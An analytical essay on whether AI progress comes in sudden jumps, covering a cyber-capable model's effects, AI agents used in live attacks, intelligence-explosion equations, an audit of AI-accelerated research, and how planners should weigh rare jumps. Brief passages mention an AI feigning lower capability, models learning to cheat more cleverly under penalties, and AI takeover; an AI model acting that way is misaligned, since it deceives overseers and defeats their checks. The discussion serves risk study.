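These claims come from a company with a product to sell, and the essay *Against credulous AI hype* argues that people should read the documents accompanying a new model as advertising. But there is some outside evidence for the effect. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 major organisations entered in public records. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May.

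It's harder to tell how much of this increase came from a better model. Finding a flaw and building an exploit (a working method of attack) are separate skills. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance at building exploits, but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The security company AISLE claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. Many organisations had also started spending much more on looking for flaws.

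The best counterexample is curl, widely used software for transferring data, whose maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite human researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading AI models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks.

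Spending also affected what the model could do. In AISI's simulation, the model kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that computer security could require defenders to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. If that's right, the effects of a new model will depend heavily on who pays to run it.

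Flaws were soon being found faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic reported in May that the main limit was now how fast people could verify, disclose and repair flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the company's plan to shift its support towards that work. AISI advised organisations to install updates promptly, control access and keep good logs, and worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on guidance for defenders. AI had made it more dangerous to ignore this advice, which would have been sensible anyway.

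### Attackers catch up

By November 2026, attackers were using AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to handle whole stages of live attacks, according to findings from Google's threat researchers and the security firm Mandiant reported in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). At least one group no longer needed a person to turn a newly released security fix into a working attack. This is possible because a fix reveals where the flaw was, and many organisations take weeks to install it.

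Other cases became public the same month. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reported a warning from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that AI agents had used a previously unknown flaw to take full control of systems running software for labelling medical images. Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, announced a data breach involving what it called "offensive agentic techniques", according to an earlier edition of Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

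Researchers often have to infer how much AI contributed to these attacks. Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti* describes a campaign against at least 22 organisations. The security firm GreyNoise believes the attackers automated it with AI agents. They also used ordinary hacking tools, and it isn't clear how they first got in. They may well have used models other than Mythos Preview, since it was only months ahead of its rivals.

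Defenders were automating too. Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu operating system, began letting paying customers install AI-written fixes before its engineers had finished checking them. Companies normally avoid taking that risk with security software, and it makes sense only if waiting has become riskier.

### Why the small steps had the larger effects

AlphaGo Zero was perhaps ten years ahead of its trend, AlexNet between three and six, and Mythos Preview about seven months. Ranking them by practical effect almost reverses that order. Measuring jumps in years understates the most recent one a little, because AI as a whole was improving much faster by 2026 and seven months of progress contained more than it would have in 2012. But the difference in effect is too large for faster progress to explain fully, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose abruptly in 2026 with little effect on anyone.

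The difference is partly due to thresholds, since an exploit either works or doesn't, and Mythos Preview could often build a working one where earlier models rarely could. What happened next depended more on deployment. AI could already find many software flaws before April 2026, but the number publicly recorded surged only after companies gave defenders access and money to look for them. Similarly, AlexNet had little effect until other researchers copied it.

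For attacks, the two are harder to separate, because a more capable model and a wider group of users arrived within months of each other. But much of the damage doesn't require the most capable model. In the campaign that GreyNoise tracked, the attackers exploited a flaw in Check Point security software that already had a patch. They also tried to exploit flaws in Microsoft products that had been public since 2020 and 2021.

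## Would AI that improves AI break the historical pattern?

AI that improves AI could break the pattern. People did the research behind almost all past technology, and the number of researchers grows slowly. If AI systems did the research instead, each improvement would add to the workforce that makes the next one, and progress could become extremely fast without a single jump. By November 2026, AI was probably speeding up the work of at least one leading AI company, but nobody had shown that the process could sustain itself.

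### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano argues for slow takeoff on the grounds that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and has almost as large an impact. If both are true of AI, systems somewhat weaker than AGI will transform the economy before AGI exists, and world output will double over four years before it doubles in one year.

Few people dispute the first claim. The second is false for technologies with a threshold, such as aeroplanes, which must fly far enough to cross an ocean, and Christiano himself calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception. Yudkowsky's main arguments are reasons to think AI is another exception, because AI just below some level would be far less useful, or far worse at improving itself.

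### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's best-known example is human evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little difference to what chimpanzees could do, but after the second, humans acquired language, mathematics and spacecraft. This took about seven million years, or 1.4 percent of the time since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about a year.

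Christiano replied that evolution was hardly selecting for science or technology. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at designing tools, so evolution did not make some easy improvements. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they will make such improvements as soon as they find them. AI Impacts makes the same argument and adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of thinking as a group.

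Yudkowsky accepted that aiming for general ability would change the curve somewhat, but he didn't think this showed that a nearly human system would come first and have a fair share of the impact. He was right that Christiano's reply doesn't prove this, but later evidence supports it, at least for software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems that still can't do many jobs now write most of the code at the companies that build them. An AI as limited as a chimpanzee would have been no use there. The last step to fully general ability could still be a big one.

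A related argument is that if a bigger brain made such a difference, more hardware might do the same for AI. AI Impacts answers that people would then already be using enormous amounts of hardware. This answer has held up, since there is no large unused reserve of cheap hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

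### One key insight

Yudkowsky also expects AGI to depend on an insight that nobody has had yet. In his example, the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly, rather than a bigger version of one that had failed. Similarly, he doesn't expect the first transformative AI to be an existing language model with more parameters.

AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare, so a simple idea probably won't cause one. This reply is weaker than the one about evolution, because nobody has compared how often simple and complex inventions caused jumps. AI Impacts says it would reconsider if simple inventions turned out to cause them often. The Wrights' aeroplane fits the reply fairly well, since it was a radical invention that was almost useless at first, but the atomic bomb doesn't fit it.

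The best recent test within AI is the fairly simple and very valuable discovery that models do much better if they learn to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's first reasoning model was at most about a year and a half ahead of trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and progress has been faster since then. The discovery mainly changed the pace of progress, though one case can't rule out a more powerful idea.

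### Just below and just above critical

Yudkowsky's third argument compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each neutron in a reactor leads to k new ones on average, so a million neutrons become a million × kⁿ after n generations. Ten thousand generations can pass within seconds. After that many, about 45 neutrons are left if k is 0.999, but there are about 22 billion if k is 1.001.

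Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't change so smoothly, and that "before" could mean a month before.

The disagreement depends on how many generations fit into a given time. After ten generations, the same two values of k give 990,000 and 1,010,000 neutrons, a difference of 2 percent. A generation of leading AI models takes months, because one training run can last three months or more. At three months each, 10,000 generations would take 2,500 years. Christiano is therefore right that little would change when AI first passed the critical point. Yudkowsky could still be right about what follows if generations become much shorter or k rises far above 1.

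A gradual crossing is also hard to notice. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which the loop can start to amplify itself before progress visibly accelerates. Progress in the model can also be fast for other reasons while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

### What each side predicted in 2021

When the two men debated directly, they spent much of the time looking for predictions they disagreed on, because Yudkowsky also expected steady growth until the catastrophe.

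They did differ about the years before it. Christiano thought AI would attract hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars, leaving less room for surprises like AlphaGo. Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical, because he expected regulation to keep useful AI off the market. He thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. He also warned that a dangerous AI might pretend to be less capable than it was, so that people could not see the danger coming from economic output or test scores.

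Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are already spending more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, which supports Christiano's view. Christiano and Yudkowsky also eventually bet on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which slightly supports Yudkowsky's view. Neither result is much evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research.

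### The feedback loop in equations

AI Impacts' reply to the idea of an intelligence explosion was that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate. It added that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth could change its mind. Several researchers have since built such models. Most start from an equation that economists use for innovation:

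growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

Here A is software efficiency, roughly how much AI work a given set of chips can do. E is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while each doubling of software efficiency divides it by 2^β. After one doubling of effort, efficiency can therefore double λ/β times before growth falls back to its earlier rate. This ratio, r, is the number of doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research effort.

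As long as people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. But suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort doubles whenever efficiency does. If twice as many researchers also do twice as much at any given moment, λ is 1, β is 1/r, and:

length of the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of the last one

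Each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 19 percent more if r is 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for the recent doubling time of training efficiency.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 5th doubling | 9 months | 4.5 months | 2.8 months |
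| 10th doubling | 21 months | 4.5 months | 1.6 months |
| 20th doubling | 10 years | 4.5 months | 15 days |
| All 20 doublings | 61 years | 7.5 years | 3.1 years |

Twenty doublings are a millionfold improvement. With an r of 1.2, they take about three years, and efficiency rises smoothly throughout. AI Impacts' method wouldn't find a jump even if all twenty happened at once, because they equal only 7.5 years of progress at the old rate, and even a moderate jump requires ten years' worth. Somebody who looked only for jumps could therefore miss an intelligence explosion.

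People outside the company might see less smooth progress. If it released a model every three months, the first new model would be about 1.6 times as efficient as its predecessor. After 28 months at the same r, each new model would be nearly five times as efficient as the one before. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that such large steps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability.

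### Is r above 1?

The best guesses for r are slightly above 1, but the uncertainty extends well below it. Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with growth in the number of researchers. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 percent ranges of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range excludes values below 1, at which the loop would die out.

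Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden also used a central value of about 1.2 in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They estimated that fully automating AI research has about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten.

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But this result depends on λ as well as r, and they use a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that λ is normally at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years if λ is 1 and almost four if λ is 0.5. Progress still accelerates in each case, but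 governments would have much more time to respond.

The estimates of r have other problems. Computing power grew quickly during the years they cover, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make r too high. They also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low. And they count researchers by the names on published papers, although much of the important work takes place in companies that publish little.

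Software eventually reaches physical limits, so r can't stay above 1 forever either, but an explosion doesn't require it to. In the table, an r of 1.2 would have to last only three years.

### What could slow the loop down

The simple equation leaves out computing power, which may be the most serious obstacle. Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to train the final model, so a million new AI researchers wouldn't help much if they all had to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs.

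Better software can reduce the computing power that experiments need, but it also lets developers train more powerful models, which may need bigger experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, Chan and colleagues think software alone probably can't cause an explosion. Nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for extra chips have been inconclusive.

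Some discoveries also work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps a great deal when computing power is plentiful but relatively little otherwise. If most discoveries are like this, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would find many improvements they couldn't yet use.

Uneven progress could end an acceleration early. Suppose training a model has two parts that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further progress on the cheaper part could save at most another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues call a short acceleration like this a growth spurt, and think spurts are likely because AI is better at some parts of the work than others. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results it can check quickly, such as making code run faster, and more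 slowly at choosing promising research directions.

Training time is another limit. In the table, doublings take less than three months from the fifth one onwards. If each required a new three-month training run, the acceleration would stop there. Companies could avoid this by improving a model without retraining it from scratch, or by gaining more from each run. Ord shows that growth can stay faster than exponential when the time between generations is fixed, as long as the gains per generation keep rising. But capability can't approach infinity at a particular date, as it does in some simple models, unless the time between generations falls towards zero.

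### Davidson's estimate of three years

Before these studies, Davidson's 2023 model was the most detailed forecast of the transition, and it also covered the period when AI can do only part of the work. In his central estimate, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them.

Davidson's estimate depends heavily on his guess that AI able to do every task would need about 10,000 times as much effective computing power (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) as AI able to do 20 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite recent growth of four- to fivefold a year in computing power and threefold in the efficiency of algorithms. Together these multiply effective computing power by 12 to 15 a year, which would close the gap in about three and a half years without any help from AI. So a takeoff as quick as Davidson's doesn't need an unusually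 powerful feedback loop. If the real gap is a millionfold, the same growth would take over five years to close it.

### How strong was the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress had begun to sustain its own acceleration. They multiplied the return on research effort, the extra research effort from better AI, and the improvement in AI from more efficient algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. With the available data, the product is above 1 only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

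They then compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is a gain of 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from a survey of the company's own staff.

This is fairly good evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining on average over those sixteen points, but weaker evidence about how strong it has been recently. If productivity doubled over the last four points alone, the recent gain would be 19 percent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

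Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own measurements, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August. But Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the second figure, and companies presumably hand over the easiest work first.

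OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that the company thought they were worth running, but it doesn't measure what they achieved, and the share may have started out tiny. GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

Even with these caveats, the figures are evidence against one version of Yudkowsky's argument. Astral Codex Ten suggested he might claim that no AI can do two-thirds of the work in groundbreaking research without being able to do all of it. AI now does a large and growing share of the work at companies that still need their researchers for the rest.

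In September 2026, Chan and colleagues reviewed much of this evidence and concluded that an intelligence explosion is possible and that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior people from two rival companies, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark's support is notable because the paper asks governments to prepare ways to constrain their work. But the paper offers little new evidence on the strength of the loop. It relies on Cunningham and colleagues for its claim that the newest systems are probably near the threshold.

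### METR's review of Anthropic

The strongest evidence came in November 2026, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes the main finding. As of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for this feedback loop.)

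METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that the pace rose by a factor of 1.9. If so, it would have risen by a factor of about 1.2 without AI, which means AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. That is a big effect on a whole company, but much smaller than the fourfold gain its engineers reported, or the eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each of them merged per day. Large gains in writing code seem to produce smaller gains in building better models, as one would expect if computing power or human judgement is limiting research.

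Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Other sceptics argued that the company's spending on chips was growing faster than its models' abilities. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, but chips used for experiments and for running AI researchers could still have contributed.

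Progress also looks steadier in the public record. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers all companies, rose at about its usual pace in the year to September 2026, while METR's data included three internal models better than any Anthropic had released. Naam (2026) argued for scepticism in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, but he wrote it in September, before METR's results came out.

If METR is right, Anthropic's progress changed pace around October 2025 without a jump. One doubling of the pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because a weaker loop can also make progress permanently faster. A better test is whether the pace rises again as the models improve, without a matching rise in chips and staff. METR found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles that would slow progress over the next year. It also found that AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions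 on its own to the key stages of training. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, which Rodriguez describes as AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

### When past technologies are a poor guide

An intelligence explosion would be a change in the pace of progress, so the base rate of jumps is the wrong number for judging how likely an explosion is. Sharp changes in pace were far more common than jumps in AI Impacts' data, but few kept compounding. The best precedents for sustained compounding are the shifts between growth modes, which are too few to give a useful base rate.

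The historical record also becomes a poor guide to timing if AI does most of the research, because past trends show how much progress came from a year of mostly human work. Yudkowsky once imagined minds that think a million times as fast as people, completing a year of thought in 31 seconds. It would be strange if they still needed a year and a half to double transistor density, as human engineers once did. Experiments and factories would slow them down, but there is no reason to expect progress to continue at the old rate.

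Jumps would then become more frequent per calendar year. If they occur at a fixed rate per year of research effort, and AI does ten years' worth of research every year, the chance of a large robust jump in a single trend would rise from about 0.1 percent a year to about 1 percent. A hundred trends would average one such jump a year instead of one a decade.

For progress to keep accelerating, r must also stay above 1 after allowing for limits on chips, data and time. If it doesn't, full automation would produce a burst of progress that gradually slows, and forecasters could go back to extrapolating trends, though from a much higher level.

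AI is also easy to copy, but this matters less than it seems to. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about ten trillion tokens a day, and that a day of expert research takes about 500,000. If AI were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, those chips could run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. All software is easy to copy, though. AI Impacts points out that a new audio player can spread to every computer at once, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Similarly, 20 million AI researchers would cause a jump only if the AI they replaced had been much worse.

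The existence of a feedback loop isn't enough either, since better computer chips have long helped engineers to design better chips.

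## How much should a rare but very large jump weigh in planning?

Even an unlikely jump in AI deserves a substantial share of planning, but it should get most of the effort only if preparing for it is several times as effective as preparing for gradual change. If the chance of a jump is 10 percent, for example, preparing for it has to be more than nine times as effective. Planners therefore need to know what their effort would achieve in each case, as well as how likely a jump is. The published probabilities are harder to use than they look.

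### What the published probabilities refer to

After his 2021 debates with Yudkowsky, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30 percent. He gave 10 to 20 percent to something like Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario, which would also count as fast by Christiano's test, so the two figures overlap. He gave similar chances to several other strange outcomes, such as AI never transforming the economy. He had also meant his test to require a more abrupt change than any in history, but accepted that he was wrong when a commenter pointed to the two ancient cases that AI Impacts had found.

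Sempere also arrived at 30 percent, but for a large robust jump at some point in the history of AI. He started from his figure of 10 percent for technologies in general and raised it, partly because he thought the language model GPT-3 might have been a jump. He said he hadn't done this in a principled way. If AI has such a jump at some point, he puts the chance at about 2 percent a year. Combined with the 30 percent, that makes the chance of a jump in any one decade only about 5.5 percent.

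A figure of 5 percent comes up repeatedly in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, the record of another 2021 discussion. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, couldn't see how to justify it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended it as a starting point. He argued that if nuclear weapons were the only technology in twenty with an immediate, enormous impact, someone who knew nothing else about a new technology should give it a 5 percent chance of having a similar impact. Shah saw no strong reason to treat AI differently.

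Sempere objected that his base rate for big jumps, 24 percent, was much higher. Shah replied that this was the chance of a jump at any time in a field's history, while the debate was about a jump just as AI reaches human level. If that period makes up a fifth of the history, 24 percent becomes about 5 percent. Shah added that AI is an old field with a lot of money in it, that nobody could point to a likely cause of a jump, and that the jump in question would have to be far bigger than most of Sempere's. These points brought Shah's estimate well below 5 percent, before he allowed for the possibility that his whole approach was wrong.

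Bensinger thought it was probably wrong to judge AGI by the base rate of jumps in other technologies. He argued that most shops don't sell books, but this is no reason to doubt that a bookshop does. Human intelligence has already taken over the world once, so he would estimate the impact of AGI from how intelligence works and ignore steam engines and telescopes. This is a good reason not to rely on the base rate alone, but it doesn't provide an alternative estimate, and people who reason from how intelligence works still disagree.

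More recent figures are mostly estimates of something other than the chance of a jump. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". That forecast dates an acceleration, which could happen without a jump.

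| Forecaster | Figure | Chance of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2021 | About 30% | World output doubling in one year before a four-year doubling is complete |
| Christiano, 2021 | 10–20% | Something like Yudkowsky's scenario |
| Sempere, 2020 | About 30% | A large robust jump at some point in the history of AI |
| Shah, 2021 | Below 5%, ignoring errors in his approach | A huge jump at about human level |
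| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | About 60% | More than three years of AI progress in one, if AI does all AI research |
| Christiano, 2026 | About 50% | An AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can |

The six figures measure different things, so all of them could be right at once and their average would be meaningless. Planners should use Shah's figure for the chance of a jump at human level, and Davidson and Houlden's for how quickly governments may have to react.

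### Where the next unit of effort does most good

It's tempting to multiply the chance of each outcome by how bad it would be, and then to prepare mainly for whichever has the larger product. But that measures the size of a problem, and a planner needs to know how much of the problem extra work would remove:

value of effort = chance of the scenario × reduction in risk if it happens

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a jump and a 90 percent chance of gradual change, and a hundred researchers can spend a year preparing for one or the other. If they prepare for a jump and one happens, they lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. If they prepare for gradual change and that happens, they lower it by 0.1 points. The expected reduction is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 points from preparing for a jump and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 points from preparing for gradual change. The researchers would therefore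 reduce risk more by preparing for gradual change, even though work on jumps is five times as effective when it's needed.

Working on gradual change can be the better choice even if most of the danger comes from jumps. Suppose that 80 percent of jumps would end in catastrophe, compared with 5 percent of gradual transitions. With a 10 percent chance of a jump, jumps contribute 8 percentage points of risk and gradual change 4.5, so jumps account for nearly two-thirds of the total. The researchers should still work on gradual change, because they can do more about it. If a catastrophe after a jump were also twice as bad, for example because nobody could recover from it, work on jumps would count for 0.10, slightly more than work on gradual change.

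If p is the chance of a jump and both kinds of catastrophe are equally bad, preparing for a jump comes first only when:

(reduction in risk under a jump) / (reduction under gradual change) > (1 − p) / p

The required ratio depends heavily on the chance of a jump. It is 19 if the chance is 5 percent, 9 if it is 10 percent, 4 if it is 20 percent and 2.3 if it is 30 percent.

The rule applies only to the next unit of effort. Early work on a problem usually achieves more than later work, so the best plan is rarely to do only one thing. Suppose a jump has a 10 percent chance of happening, and each doubling of effort on jumps removes 0.5 points of risk if one does. Suppose also that each doubling of effort on gradual change removes 0.1 points if change is gradual. Weighted by probability, these benefits are 0.05 and 0.09 points, and the best plan divides effort in that ratio, with about 36 percent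 going to jumps. If hardly anybody is working on jumps now, the next researcher should probably do so.

These numbers are made up, but they show that anyone who wants to prioritize jumps has to argue that work on them is unusually effective or unusually neglected.

### Reasons to give jumps extra weight

Leo Gao, an AI safety researcher, lists the main reasons in *takes on takeoff*. Gao's biggest concern is that safety methods that work before a jump may stop working after it. Researchers can test their methods only on the systems they have, so good results might mean little if the next system works differently inside, and could even do harm by making people feel safer than they are.

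Some safety methods depend on small steps. In one family of proposals, people check a weak AI system, which then helps them check a slightly stronger one, and so on. Each supervisor has to understand the next system well enough to notice when it is cheating. This method fails if the step between two systems is too big, even if the step isn't a jump by AI Impacts' standard. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, efficiency rose smoothly, but each new model was eventually almost five times as efficient as the last. To keep the steps small, developers would have to take the time to check the versions in between.

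Gao also expects a jump to leave less time for everything else. There may be little or no time between a warning shot (an alarming but survivable accident) and an irreversible disaster. Governments and companies would find it harder to agree to slow down and to know when they needed to.

In an article for *Time*, excerpted in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, Yudkowsky argued that nobody would survive a failed attempt to control superhuman AI, so people couldn't learn from the failure and try again as they normally do. He thought making such systems safe could easily take at least thirty years, half the time it had taken to reach the AI of 2023.

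This argument doesn't strictly require a jump, because even under steady progress some system will be the first that could defeat everyone. But steady progress lets people practise on slightly less capable systems whose failures they can survive. The argument for giving jumps extra weight is that a jump would make this practice much less informative.

How much less depends on the kind of jump. Gao distinguishes an unexpected breakthrough from two changes that might come from just making models bigger. In one, a technique that had always failed suddenly succeeds, and the new systems work differently internally. Many companies might discover this at about the same time, so nobody would gain a large lead, but their safety methods could all fail at once. In the other, the system works internally in much the same way as before but becomes good enough to behave very differently, so safety methods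 that rely on its inner workings might still work.

### Reasons to give gradual change more

Gradual change is more likely on most of these estimates, and there is more that people can do about it. Researchers can study the systems that exist, see which methods fail and fix them. Christiano reports, for example, that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by learning to cheat more cleverly. Knowing about this flaw helps researchers improve the methods. Preparing for a jump is harder because nobody knows what the new system will be like. Gao points out that researchers have many ideas that don't work yet, and that it's very hard to tell which would start working with a few hundred or a few thousand times more computing power.

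Gradual change isn't necessarily safe either. Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, said in 2021 that he expected AI's performance to improve fairly continuously, but that this didn't mean AI would be safe or even that the risk would emerge gradually. Five years later, he thinks the risk of an AI takeover is exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He expects much faster progress within a year or two, so he isn't estimating the risk from slow change, but his argument doesn't depend on a jump.

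*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without a jump and without any AI system trying to seize power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, that need weakens. Each step can look sensible at the time, because a company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI will outcompete one that doesn't. People might see this happening for years and still be unable to stop it, because anyone who held back would fall behind.

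This argument is theoretical, and voters and owners could use their remaining power to protect themselves. Still, it undermines the assumption that plenty of warning is enough. For some problems, the hard part is getting everybody to act on a warning, so a slow takeoff helps less than one might hope.

### Do tiny probabilities justify anything?

A common objection to planning for extreme events is that large enough stakes can justify anything. Suppose a stranger promises to save 10²⁰ lives in exchange for your wallet. If you think he has a one in a trillion chance of telling the truth, the expected benefit is 100 million lives. Hardly anyone would hand over the wallet, and anyone who did could be exploited again by another stranger who promised to save even more lives.

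This objection largely doesn't apply to chances of 5 to 30 percent. The chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette is about 17 percent, and refusing to play doesn't take exotic reasoning. The stakes don't have to be astronomical either. In the example above, a year's work on jumps lowers the total risk by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, that reduction would save four million lives on average, without counting future generations.

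The case for preparing for a jump depends on the chance that the work makes a difference, not just on the chance of a jump. If the researchers had only a one in a trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe, a 30 percent chance of a jump wouldn't justify their project. Someone who asks for money to prepare for a jump should therefore explain both why a jump is plausible and how the preparation would help.

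Another objection is that such probabilities are invented. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, saying a number isn't scientific just because a scientist said it. Hinton replied that he meant only that the danger was serious, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

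Huang is right that nobody calculated this figure from data. But an estimate close to zero would be no more scientific, and people have to make decisions about AI either way. Hinton's comparison shows that 10 percent is a lot, but not what to do about it, because waiting for another bus is usually a small inconvenience, while delaying AI would also delay its benefits.

### Estimating events that have never happened

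Past losses are a poor guide to extreme events, because when a few huge events make up much of the total, a short record usually contains none of them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses Nassim Taleb's term "the Lucretius problem" for the mistake of assuming that nothing worse than the past can happen. The paper argues that the difficulty with AI goes beyond unknown probabilities, because nobody has even imagined some of the possible disasters.

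Carpenter and colleagues propose having one group write detailed stories about disasters and another group, of insurance underwriters, estimate the probability and cost of each. The American government already does something similar for terrorism. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the time of day, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. No such attack had ever happened. Carpenter and colleagues would publish each story with its estimates and then repeat the process, so that fewer possible disasters remain unimagined.

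The simplest version of their model treats disasters as random events with random costs, which gives:

expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event

Suppose the only AI accidents so far have cost $1 billion each and happened once every two years. Based on that record, the expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. If underwriters then consider a new scenario, a disaster that would cost $500 billion, and give it a 1 in 200 chance each year, the expected loss rises by $2.5 billion to $3 billion a year, six times the estimate from the record alone.

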